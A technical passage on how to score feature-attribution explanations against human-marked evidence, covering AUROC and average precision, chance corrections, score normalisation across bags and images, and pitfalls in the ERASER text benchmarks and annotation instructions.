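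As a compromise for people who care about the top of the list, Richardson and colleagues suggest computing AUROC only up to a false positive rate of 0.1 and rescaling it so that random ranking still scores 0.5. When they compared two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target, the better model led by 0.02 on full AUROC, 0.07 on the partial version and 0.09 on AUPRC. The partial version works less well for short inputs because, with ten or fewer irrelevant elements and no ties, it depends only on how much of the evidence ranks above every irrelevant element.

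### Easy elements raise AUROC

Adding irrelevant elements leaves AUROC unchanged only if they are as hard to rank as the existing ones. In a second test on the antibody data, Richardson and colleagues added copies of the lowest-scoring negative case, and AUROC rose while AUPRC did not change.

Such inputs are common, because images have blank borders and software pads sentences with empty tokens to a standard length. If the film review had eight padding tokens with a gradient score of zero, they would all rank last and raise the gradient method's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94, even though the order of the seven real tokens would not change. AP would stay at 0.81. Evaluators should therefore remove padding before scoring and be suspicious of a high AUROC on images that are mostly plain background.

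### Correcting average precision for chance

A simple correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect ranking at 1:

Corrected AP = (AP − chance AP) / (1 − chance AP)

On the bag of five, the correction lowers GABMIL's AP from 0.75 to 0.39 and PMA's from 0.583 to −0.02. The corresponding correction for AUROC, 2 × AUROC − 1, gives both models 0.33.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applies a version of this correction because its planted evidence fills 20% of some time series and 40% of others. Baer (2026) offers normalised forms of both metrics in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for the same kind of test. The 2025 study uses the evidence share in place of chance AP, which is nearly right for its series of 150 time steps but would be badly wrong on short inputs. With AP computed by steps, a random ranking would get an average corrected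 score of (*Hₙ* − 1)/(*n* − 1) instead of 0, which is 0.03 for 150 elements, 0.21 for 10 and 0.32 for 5. Evaluators whose software joins the points of the curve differently can estimate the chance level by scoring random numbers against the same masks with the same code.

Even with the exact chance level, the correction makes scores comparable only at the two ends of the scale. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling as above, and each result still changed with the class ratio. The earlier threshold, which selects 80% of the evidence and 10% of the rest, shows why. Suppose that the order is random within the selected elements and within the others, and that the input is long enough for chance AP to equal the evidence share.

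| Evidence share | AUROC | AP | Corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The explanation separates evidence from other elements equally well in every row, but its corrected AP falls from 0.64 to 0.05. In the time-series study, corrected scores were higher for the class with the longer stretch of evidence in three of the four datasets that varied length. The larger share of evidence would produce some of that gap even if the methods ranked both classes equally well. It can't explain all of it, because going from a share of 0.2 to 0.4 raises the score in the table by less than a third, while in one of those datasets the score more than doubled. The class with the stronger signal also scored higher in all four datasets where both classes had equally long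 evidence.

Correcting AP for chance does not remove the effect of padding either. The eight extra tokens leave the gradient method's AP at 0.81 but lower the chance level from 0.58 to 0.33, so corrected AP rises from 0.54 to 0.71.

Another approach is to change the sample instead of the score. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual situations in reinforcement learning, matches its samples so that an uninformative detector has an AUPRC of about 0.5 instead of 0.668. An evaluator of explanations could likewise sample one irrelevant element for each evidence element in an input. This makes the evidence share the same for every input, but it discards data, and short inputs have little to spare.

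### Noise on short inputs

Two evidence elements can be paired with three others in six ways, so without ties AUROC can only take the values 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. For each of Bestgen's ten rankings, counting the pairs in which the evidence element ranks higher gives the full distribution of AUROC under chance.

| AUROC | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
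| Rankings out of 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Over the ten equally likely random rankings, AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Four of the ten score at least as high as GABMIL and PMA, and one is perfect. A single bag of this size therefore can't show that a model finds key instances, even if the model ranks both of them first. AP has a standard deviation of 0.21 over the same rankings, and Manzhos and colleagues give a general formula for its variance.

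For AUROC without ties, the standard deviation under random ranking is:

√[(*n* + 1) / (12 × *m* × (*n* − *m*))]

Longer inputs make AUROC more precise only up to a limit set by the scarcer class. With three evidence elements, the standard deviation is 0.24 for an input of 7 elements and 0.17 for one of 50, and it stays at about 0.17 however long the input becomes. An image with thousands of pixels can give a precise AUROC if the evidence covers hundreds of them. However, the formula assumes a fully random order, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, so it understates the uncertainty.

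On the film review, SHAP has an AUROC of 0.67 and the gradient method has 0.83. The difference is smaller than one standard deviation of the AUROC of a random ranking.

### Averages and intervals

Scoring many inputs reduces this noise. Evaluators usually compute the metric within each input and average the results, so that every input counts equally. Pooling the elements of all inputs into one ranking measures something different. If a model randomly ranks the items in 100 bags, each containing five items of which two are key instances, its average AUROC has a standard error of 0.29/√100, or 0.029. Averages between about 0.44 and 0.56 are therefore consistent with chance. With 1,000 bags, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52.

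Chance AP differs between inputs, so an evaluator who reports mean AP should report the mean chance AP next to it. Correcting each input's AP for chance before averaging is riskier, because the correction divides by 1 − chance AP, which is small when most elements are evidence. In an input with four evidence elements out of five, the worst possible ranking has a corrected AP of −1.36, and a few such inputs can noticeably lower the dataset's average.

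Real scores don't follow the formula for random rankings, and inputs differ in length and difficulty, so an interval should come from the data. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, does this in four steps:

1. Compute one score for each input.
2. Draw as many inputs as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
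3. Average the scores of the inputs drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

The evaluator should resample whole inputs. The elements of one input share a prediction, so resampling them separately would treat fifty words of one review as fifty independent tests. If several inputs come from the same source, such as slides from one patient, the evaluator should resample patients instead.

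To compare two explanation methods, the evaluator should subtract one method's score from the other's on each input and resample the differences. Some inputs are hard for every method, and subtracting removes that shared variation. The interval for the difference is therefore usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest, and two methods can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap. The interval for the difference reflects only variation from the choice of inputs. Training the model again could also change the importance scores, and measuring that effect requires several trained models.

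## Comparing scores across inputs of different size

Evaluators can compute AUROC or average precision for each input and average the results, or they can pool the elements of all inputs into one ranking. The first method only compares elements of the same input. Pooling also compares elements of different inputs, such as a word in one review with a word in another, which makes sense only if an importance score means the same thing in both. Often it doesn't, and one common reason is that the inputs differ in size.

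### Attention weights shrink as bags grow

Suppose that a model gives the *N* items in a bag the raw attention values *u*₁ to *u_N*. The softmax function turns them into weights:

Weight of item *i* = exp(*uᵢ*) / [exp(*u*₁) + ... + exp(*u_N*)]

The weights in a bag of *N* sum to 1, so their average is 1/*N*. A weight of 0.2 is below average in a bag of three and twice the average in a bag of ten. Tumour slides produce far larger bags. Chraki and colleagues measure the computing resources their models use on a bag of 10,000 patches, where the average weight would be 0.0001.

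Xu and colleagues varied bag size in their experiments with handwritten digits, which shows how much a weight's meaning can change within one study.

| Average items per bag | Typical average weight | Average key instances per bag | Most key instances in one bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 10 |

A fixed threshold of 0.1 would select any item of at least average weight in the small bags, but in the large ones an item would need five times the average. The threshold also limits how many items a model can select. If the weights sum to 1, at most ten can reach 0.1, so in the bag with 15 key instances this threshold would miss at least five of them.

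Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing AUROC and AP for each bag separately and then averaging over bags, so dividing a bag's scores by a larger or smaller total doesn't affect the result. They do not say how a threshold should change with bag size.

SHAP scores have the same problem as attention. They add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction, so in a long text more words share a total of about the same size.

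### Two perfect rankings that pool badly

Two small invented bags show what pooling does to softmax weights. Each contains one key instance, and each model output ranks it first.

| Bag | Items | Weight of the key instance | Weights of the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| B | 10 | 0.19 | 0.09 (nine times) |

Each bag has an AUROC and an AP of 1. In the pooled ranking, however, the key instance of bag B comes fourth, below both irrelevant items in bag A. The two key instances and eleven other items in the pool make 22 pairs, and 20 are in the right order, so pooled AUROC is 20/22, or 0.909. Precision is 1/1 at the first key instance and 2/4 at the second, so pooled AP is the mean of these, 0.75.

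Both errors come from pairs that span the two bags. In general, pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two quantities:

Pooled AUROC = *w* × (share of within-input pairs in the right order) + (1 − *w*) × (share of between-input pairs in the right order)

Here *w* is the fraction of all pairs whose two elements come from the same input. For bags A and B it is 11/22, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9/11 = 0.909. *w* falls quickly as the dataset grows. If all inputs have the same length and the same amount of evidence, *w* is 1 divided by the number of inputs. With 100 such inputs, 99% of the pairs behind a pooled AUROC compare elements of different inputs. Only the remaining 1% reflect the ranking within each input, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an explanation is good.

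### Multiplying by the number of items

The obvious fix is to multiply every weight by *N*, so that the average is 1 in every bag. Applying a threshold *t* to the new scores is the same as applying *t*/*N* to the original weights, so rescaling is one possible answer to the question that Xu and colleagues left open.

It works for the first two bags. The key instances now score 1.5 in bag A and 1.9 in bag B, and no other item scores above 0.9, so pooled AUROC and AP are both 1.

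Now take two other bags, again ranked perfectly.

| Bag | Items | Weights of key instances | Weights of the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2, then 0.0375 (eight times) |

Here the original weights rank every key instance above every other item when pooled, because all four key instances have weights of at least 0.3 and no other item exceeds 0.2. Multiplying by *N* raises the three key instances in bag C to 1.2, but it raises the strongest irrelevant item in bag D to 2. That item now outscores those three key instances, so 37 of the 40 pairs are in the right order. Pooled AUROC falls from 1 to 0.925 and pooled AP from 1 to 0.85.

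Multiplying each attention weight by the number of items, *N*, does not make scores comparable across bags, because the scores still depend on the number of key instances. If *m* key instances share all the attention equally, each has a weight of 1/*m* and a score of *N*/*m*. An ideal model would give a key instance a score of 10 in a bag where one item in ten is evidence, but 1.33 in a bag where three in four are. Correcting for this would require knowing the number of key instances, which is part of what the explanation is meant to identify.

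### Min-max scaling

Another common choice is to stretch the scores of each input so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

Scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

This fixes both pairs of bags, because the top item in each of those bags is a key instance and min-max scaling always gives the top item a 1. That becomes a problem when an input contains no evidence. Suppose bag E has four irrelevant items with weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Weights this close to even are about the clearest sign softmax attention can give that a bag contains no evidence. Min-max scaling turns them into 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so an irrelevant item ties with the key instances of the other bags.

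| Bags pooled | Original weights: AUROC, AP | Multiplied by *N*: AUROC, AP | Min-max scaled: AUROC, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.909, 0.750 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C and D | 1, 1 | 0.925, 0.850 | 1, 1 |
| A, B and E | 0.800, 0.625 | 1, 1 | 0.967, 0.667 |

None of the three is best in every row. A per-input evaluation would leave out bag E, because AUROC is undefined for an input that contains no evidence. It therefore can't penalise a method for highlighting something in such an input. Pooling the inputs can penalise this, but only if the scaling has not already removed the difference between strong and weak highlights.

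One way around the problem is to decide first whether an input contains any evidence. In *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) apply min-max scaling and a threshold only to bags that the model predicts to be positive. A bag wrongly predicted to be positive still produces at least one false key instance. They also had to choose the threshold separately for each model and dataset, from five values between 0.1 and 0.5, so scaling did not give them a single threshold that worked for all of them.

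Min-max scaling can also fail when every bag contains evidence, because any scaling relative to the highest score gives the other key instances low values when one of them dominates. Shin and colleagues observe that attention tends to concentrate on a few easily recognised key instances and neglect the rest. Suppose that a bag has two key instances with weights of 0.70 and 0.15, and two other items with 0.10 and 0.05. The ranking within the bag is perfect, but the second key instance scales to 0.15, below the 0.33 of an irrelevant item in bag A.

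### Scores from before the softmax

Because the softmax makes scores depend on bag size, some researchers use the unnormalized values instead. In *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the softmax numerator, exp(*uᵢ*), without dividing by the sum. They say this removes the effect of the number of items and makes items comparable across bags.

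The first half of that claim is correct. In the standard architecture, one network computes each item's raw value from that item's features alone, so a patch of tissue gets the same value on a slide with 100 patches as on one with 10,000.

Raw values are harder to compare across bags, because ordinary training does little to make them comparable. Adding the same constant to every raw value in a bag multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the weights don't change. In the equations that Chraki and colleagues give for the standard model, the raw values affect the prediction only through those weights, so the prediction and the training loss don't change either. Training therefore constrains the differences between raw values within a bag, but not their overall level.

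For example, raw values of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do raw values of 7, 6 and 5. If the first item in each bag is the key instance, pooling the weights gives an AUROC of 1. Pooling the raw values gives 0.75, because the irrelevant items with values 6 and 5 rank above the key instance with value 2.

How far real models drift in this way depends on the data. A network that scores items one at a time can't add an arbitrary constant to each bag's scores, since its input doesn't identify the bag. But the patches of one slide share features, such as the colour of the stain, and the network can use these to raise or lower all the slide's scores without increasing its loss. Models that combine information across items before computing attention can shift the scores even more freely.

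Cai and colleagues add two things that address this. They multiply the unnormalised attention by the item's own contribution to the class score, on the grounds that a model may attend strongly to typical healthy tissue because it supports a negative diagnosis. The product is positive for items that support the class and negative for items that count against it. They also add a training loss that compares slides with one another. In its basic form, it penalises the model in three cases:

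- The highest-scoring patch of a positive slide scores below the highest-scoring patch of a negative slide.
- The highest-scoring patch of a positive slide scores below 0.
- The highest-scoring patch of a negative slide scores above 0.

This gives different slides a shared reference point and is a better basis for pooling than dropping the denominator alone. In training, Cai and colleagues apply the loss to a fixed number of the highest-scoring patches on each slide, so it still does not act directly on the other patches. None of these three penalties prevents an irrelevant patch on one positive slide from outscoring a tumour patch on another.

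When grading explanations, Chraki and colleagues apply the sigmoid function to the raw values, which maps each one separately into the range from 0 to 1. They define their metric within a single bag, where the sigmoid and the softmax give the same AUROC and AP because both preserve the order of the raw values. Rounding is the one exception. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid of any value above about 17 is exactly 1, so very confident models can give tied scores. If someone pooled the scores across bags, the level of each bag would affect the result again. Their training method adds a second set of attention values, but compares it only with the first set for the same bag.

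### Normalisation in object localisation

Research on locating objects in photographs gives the clearest measurement of how much these choices matter. A class activation map is a grid of scores that a classifier computes from its last layer of image features, with high scores where those features support the class. Choe and colleagues introduced pixel AP to grade these maps, pooling the pixels of all test images. They min-max scaled each map to put the images on a common scale.

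Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, changed how the maps were scaled while keeping the same classifiers. The table shows the pooled pixel AP of the original class activation maps, averaged over three network architectures, on OpenImages, a collection of photographs with object outlines.

| Scaling | Formula for a score *s* | Pixel AP |
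|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (*s* − min) / (max − min) | 60.0% |
| Maximum | *s* / max | 61.4% |
| Upper percentile | (*s* − min) / 90th percentile of (*s* − min) | 57.2% |
| Lower percentile | (*s* − *P*) / (max − *P*), where *P* is a low percentile | 60.6% |

The best and worst scalings differ by 4.2 points. Kim and colleagues also tested five newer localisation methods, and under min-max scaling the best and worst of all six differed by only 3.8 points.

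Scaling distorts comparisons less when every method uses the same one. On OpenImages, the six methods ranked in the same order under all four scalings. Comparisons can mislead when each method keeps the scaling from its own paper, as had been usual. Kim and colleagues report that the original class activation maps used the maximum, while CutMix, one of the newer methods, used min-max. The original maps lead CutMix by 1.9 points with those settings, but by only 0.05 when both use the maximum.

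Kim and colleagues trace the weakness of min-max scaling to images with a few exceptionally low scores. Suppose an image's background scores 0 and its object scores 0.4. If the lowest score is 0, the background stays at 0 after scaling. But if a single pixel scores −0.4, the background moves up to 0.5 and outranks the fainter parts of objects in other images. Dividing by the maximum avoids this because a background of 0 stays at 0.

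As formulas, all four scalings are increasing straight-line functions of the scores within one image, provided that the divisor is positive, so they would leave a per-image AP unchanged. In practice, the percentile versions can also create ties. Dividing by the 90th percentile pushes the top tenth of pixels above 1, and Kim and colleagues describe the final maps as running from 0 to 1, which implies that all those pixels are tied. AP is most sensitive to the top of the ranking, so these ties may account for some of the 57.2%, in addition to any poorer match between images.

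Percentiles are even riskier for short inputs. The 90th percentile of three weights lies between the top two, and its exact value depends on the software's interpolation rule. With linear interpolation, the upper-percentile formula gives the key instance 1.15 in bag A and 10 in bag B, although both bags have perfect rankings. The divisor is zero when more than nine tenths of an explanation's elements share the lowest score.

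No scaling method was best in every case. Kim and colleagues' lower-percentile version did best on average for the original maps on two other image collections, which were scored by the accuracy of boxes drawn around objects. But its best percentile ranged from 25 to 60 across those collections and networks, and on OpenImages any percentile above zero gave worse results than zero. When Kim and colleagues set the classifier's negative weights to zero before computing the maps, min-max scaling became the best choice on OpenImages. They recommend choosing the scaling to suit the dataset and the network. Evaluators using a pooled metric should therefore choose the scaling on separate data, give every method the same opportunity to tune it, and report it.

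### Which question each score answers

A per-input score measures how well an explanation ranks the elements of a single input. A pooled score measures how well one threshold could separate evidence from everything else across the whole dataset. The pooled score matters for software that highlights regions automatically using a preset cut-off. It matters much less to a reader who sees one heatmap at a time, especially if the display stretches each map to the full range of colours.

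The two scores also weight the data differently. An average over inputs counts a sentence with one evidence word as much as a document with a hundred. Pooled AP counts the document a hundred times as much, because each evidence word has the same influence on recall.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, report both kinds of pixel AP, which they call image-level and dataset-level. They value the image-level score because it gives equal weight to images with large and small lesions, and the dataset-level score because it helps users choose an operating threshold. Their system combines two maps, a coarse one from a global network that scores the whole mammogram and a detailed one from a local network that then scores one selected patch. The table gives results for each map, with the networks trained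 separately, and for the average of the two maps.

| Map | Malignant: image-level | Malignant: dataset-level | Benign: image-level | Benign: dataset-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.363 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.140 |
| Local | 0.444 | 0.207 | 0.337 | 0.126 |
| Average of both | 0.449 | 0.340 | 0.382 | 0.191 |

The local map is better on the image-level score and worse on the dataset-level score, for both kinds of lesion. Liu and colleagues describe two failures of the local map that help to explain this. Sometimes the system selects a patch that doesn't contain the lesion, so the map fails completely. Sometimes the lesion is larger than the patch, so the map covers only part of it. When scores are averaged over images, a complete failure affects only one image's score. When pixels from all images are pooled, high scores in a wrongly chosen patch are ranked against lesion pixels from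 every other mammogram, and a large lesion that is only partly covered adds many lesion pixels with low scores. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from these two effects and how much comes from differences of scale between images.

The choice of score would also have changed the design of the system. After training the networks together, Liu and colleagues tried different mixtures of the two maps. For malignant lesions, the image-level score was highest with 10% of the weight on the global map, while the dataset-level score was highest with 50%. In their comparison of complete models, however, both scores ranked the models in the same order.

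A pooled score can also be too high. For example, two images might have ten pixels each, with nine evidence pixels in the first and one in the second. If an explanation assigns 0.9 to every pixel of the first image and 0.1 to every pixel of the second, it doesn't show where the evidence is within either image, and the per-image AUROC is 0.5 for both. Yet pooled AUROC is 0.90 and pooled AP is 0.86, because the image with more evidence has the higher scores. Softmax weights could not produce this effect for two inputs of equal size, since their averages would be equal, but raw attention or gradient scores could. The problem is especially likely in datasets that mix positive inputs with inputs that contain no evidence, because a good classifier whose scores are simply higher on positive inputs will do well.

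An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the scores within each input and recomputing the pooled metric. The shuffled result shows how much of the score comes from differences between inputs. In the example, the shuffled result would still be 0.90. For a bootstrap interval, the evaluator should resample inputs, pool the elements of each sample, and compute the metric once per sample.

In a study of text explanations, Mihaila computes one AUROC per dataset by pooling the tokens of all the test sentences. The proposed explainer, ExpNet, had the highest F1 on all three datasets but the highest AUROC on only one, the film reviews. Mihaila interprets this to mean that ExpNet is better at selecting the right set of tokens, while some gradient-based methods may preserve the ranking better.

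The two metrics also differ in a way that complicates this reading. Under the top-*k* rule, the F1 of the established methods depends only on the order of tokens within each sentence, even though the study adds up the counts over all sentences. The pooled AUROC for the same methods depends mostly on comparisons between sentences. One of these methods uses BERT's attention weights directly. Those weights sum to 1 over a sentence, so its scores shrink in longer sentences just as they do in larger bags. ExpNet is trained to give important tokens a value near 1 and the rest a value near 0 in every sentence, and its F1 relies on a single cut-off of 0.5. A pooled score is therefore a reasonable test of ExpNet. But ExpNet computes its scores from 24 attention weights per token and does not take sentence length as an input, so some effect of length may remain. An average of per-sentence AUROCs would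 show whether the gradient-based methods rank the tokens within a sentence better or just have more consistent scores from one sentence to the next.

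## Tests against evidence marked by people

Researchers have tested importance scores against annotators' masks mainly on text and photographs. In both, scores computed without the model can do surprisingly well, so every result needs a baseline.

### Seven text datasets

The inputs in ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues assembled in 2019 and 2020, range from pairs of short sentences to full medical articles.

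| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Evidence share | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a clinical trial report that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome? | 4,761 | 1.4% | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 7.1% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 7.5% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 21.6% | 0.85 |
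| MultiRC | Is an answer to a reading question true or false? | 303 | 18.5% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 27.1% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 25.6% | 0.74 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of marks agree beyond chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

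Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most words are unmarked. Two people who each mark a random 10% of the words agree on 82% of them, but their kappa is 0. DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in ERASER as substantial or better. The figures for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are generous, however, because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes their own vote. The highest value, for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents.

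These figures also suggest how high an explanation could reasonably score. On BoolQ, a single annotator had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.73 against the majority, averaged over documents. People who read the article and understood the question still missed more than a quarter of the agreed evidence, so it is unreasonable to expect an explanation to reach 1.

### What random scores earn

DeYoung and colleagues report AUPRC for explanations that give every token a score. They trained one model per dataset and scored the tokens with attention, gradients and LIME. As a baseline, they also gave the tokens random scores and averaged the results of ten runs. The numbers in brackets below are corrected for chance, using the random result as the chance level, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect.

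| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 (0.50) | 0.016 (0.00) | 0.014 (0.00) |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 (0.49) | 0.072 (0.00) | 0.073 (0.00) |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 (0.21) | 0.385 (0.17) | 0.280 (0.03) |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 (−0.01) | 0.232 (−0.02) | 0.291 (0.06) |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 (0.07) | 0.224 (0.05) | 0.208 (0.03) |
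| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 (0.03) | 0.585 (−0.02) | 0.544 (−0.12) |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 (0.06) | 0.416 (0.09) | 0.513 (0.24) |

Attention's 0.606 on CoS-E is the highest raw score in the table, but random numbers get almost exactly the same score there. LIME has a higher raw score on CoS-E than on e-SNLI, but it is worse than random on CoS-E and clearly better than random on e-SNLI.

The results on FEVER are more troubling because attention and gradients pick out the marked passages no better than chance. Yet the model classifies claims well, with an F1 of 0.87, and the annotators agreed with one another more than on any other dataset. Either the model relies on something other than the marked passages or these two methods don't show what it relies on, and we can't determine which from the AUPRC.

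The random column is also a check on the data. For five of the seven datasets, the chance formula from the earlier section reproduces the random result to within 0.02. On CoS-E, it predicts about 0.35, but the random result is 0.594, possibly because the 28 tokens include the answer options as well as the question. If the evaluation covered only the question, and 7 of the question's 14 tokens were evidence, the chance level would be 0.59. DeYoung and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Anyone who used the published evidence share to correct the CoS-E results for chance would have wrongly concluded that attention succeeded on this dataset.

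### An attention score that looks too good

Attention's results on Evidence Inference and BoolQ are hard to believe. On Evidence Inference, the model sorts trials into three outcomes with an F1 of only 0.43, and gradients and LIME find none of the marked evidence. Yet attention in the same model appears to locate that evidence very well, even though it makes up only 1.4% of a 4,761-token article.

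Tied scores are a likely cause. As an earlier section showed, an explanation that gives every element the same score gets (1 + evidence share) / 2 if the software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. For Evidence Inference that is 0.507, and attention scored 0.506. For BoolQ it is about 0.54, and attention scored 0.525. The BoolQ match is less exact, but still far closer than one would expect from a weak model's attention.

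Long documents make such ties plausible. Attention weights over 4,761 tokens average 0.00021, so if a program saved them to four decimal places, most would become 0.0002. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (2023) also reports crowded scores, but from a different attention method that gives each token its own score between 0 and 1. In long documents, most of the scores were close to 1. The suspected cause was that training adjusted only the highest and lowest scores in each document, about 5% of the tokens.

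The explanation for ERASER remains an inference. The artefact needs exact ties, because scores that are merely close together still have an order, and the ERASER paper doesn't report how the weights were stored or how the software joined the points. The later source code of ferret, the library behind the film review example, lends some support, as it labels its AUPRC as ERASER's metric and computes it with straight lines. Recomputing the two results as AP, with steps, would be a simple way to settle the question. If all the weights are tied, attention's score on Evidence Inference will fall from 0.506 to about 0.014.

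DeYoung and colleagues concluded from the AUPRC results that attention matches people's markings better than the other methods do. Without the two suspect datasets, attention scores highest on three of the remaining five, and on CoS-E it beats random numbers by only 0.012. LIME scores highest on the other two, so these results give only weak support for preferring attention in general.

The same problem can arise on short inputs. The ferret code has an option that sets all negative scores to zero before computing the metric. For the film review, this option would turn the seven negative scores from one variant of integrated gradients into zeros, and the straight-line area would be (1 + 3/7) / 2, or 0.71. LIME would get 0.59 under the same option, even though it ranks "nap" first.

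### Evidence that nobody marked

An annotator who has found one convincing passage has little reason to look for a second. DeYoung and colleagues therefore distinguish marks that are sufficient to justify a label from marks that cover all the evidence. For three datasets, they paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes to mark one article in Evidence Inference, at a cost of 13 dollars.

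With the fuller masks, the share of text marked as evidence rose from 1.4% to 4.5% in Evidence Inference, because there were about five marked passages per question instead of 1.3. In Movie Reviews, it rose from 7.5% to 19.1%, because annotators marked more and longer passages. The fuller masks cover only 101 questions and 50 reviews, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the original masks left out well over half of the evidence.

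Evidence that people left unmarked affects precision and recall differently. If an explanation ranks unmarked evidence highly, that evidence counts as a false positive and makes precision too low. Recall counts only the marked evidence, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation found the rest. As a result, an explanation that finds all of the evidence scores lower than one that finds only the marked passages, which gets a perfect score.

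The published shares indicate roughly how large the effect is. An example is an explanation that ranks all the evidence in the fuller mask, in random order, above everything else and is graded against the original mask.

| Dataset | Share of the evidence that the original mask marks | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 39% | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Evidence Inference | 31% | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The explanation is perfect, but its AP is below 0.5. Its AUROC barely drops, because the unmarked evidence is a small part of everything labeled irrelevant in the mask. This is a good reason to report AUROC alongside AP when annotators have probably missed evidence.

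Masks can also include too much. In most of the ERASER datasets, annotators marked whole sentences, although only a few words in a sentence may decide the answer. Suppose an article of 4,761 tokens has one marked sentence of 40 tokens, and an explanation ranks the ten decisive words in that sentence first and all other tokens at random. Its AP is about 0.26 and its AUROC about 0.63. The mask lowers AUROC as well as AP because the other 30 marked tokens are scattered through the ranking. Sentence-level masks may partly explain why attention and gradients did so badly on FEVER, where a marked passage averages about 30 tokens.

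One remedy for coarse masks is to score sentences instead of tokens, for example by averaging the token scores in each sentence. This changes the share of elements that count as evidence, so the chance level has to be computed again.

### How instructions change the mask

The evidence people mark depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested both factors with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They chose 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, all with clear and correct labels. Three workers annotated each item.

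The platform rates workers by the percentage of their past tasks that clients accepted. Among workers rated above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no words marked, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. Among workers rated above 95%, 1.7% had none marked. But even at the highest rating level, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word, or mostly punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). They therefore selected reliable workers by hand for the second part of the study.

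In that part, they varied the instructions for the same texts. In some versions, they asked workers to mark words that "support" the label, and in others, words that are critical for predicting it. Two versions added examples, one with isolated words and the other with whole phrases. In a final version, they asked workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the label.

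Small changes in wording had no clear effect, but the choice of examples did. Workers shown marked phrases marked more of the text, and more stop words, than workers shown marked words. The removal question produced the shortest masks and the fewest stop words. It also increased agreement between workers on some of the data, while the examples did not.

All of these masks are reasonable records of which words matter, but the same explanation can score differently against each. Chiang and Lee found that the plausibility of some explanation methods depended on the instructions given to annotators. Asking annotators to mark phrases favors methods that spread their scores over phrases, while the removal question favors methods that isolate single words. Longer masks also raise the chance level of AP, so raw AP values from two annotation projects are not comparable, even for the same texts.

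According to Chiang and Lee, information about the annotators is available for only three of the seven ERASER datasets, and the annotation instructions for those three are missing. A study that collects new masks should publish its instructions and, ideally, every annotator's marks instead of only the majority vote. Evaluators can then score each explanation against each annotator's marks separately and check whether the ranking of the methods changes.

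### An explainer trained on people's marks

Unlike the methods in ERASER, Mihaila's ExpNet learns from people's marks how to turn BERT's attention weights into importance scores. Mihaila uses three datasets: SST-2, the hateful posts of HateXplain, and ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a grammar dataset. To test whether the learned patterns carry over to a new dataset, Mihaila trains ExpNet on each pair of datasets and tests it on the third. People marked the test sentences, but most of the training marks for SST-2 and CoLA came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Mihaila chose because its marks matched people's best in a trial on HateXplain.

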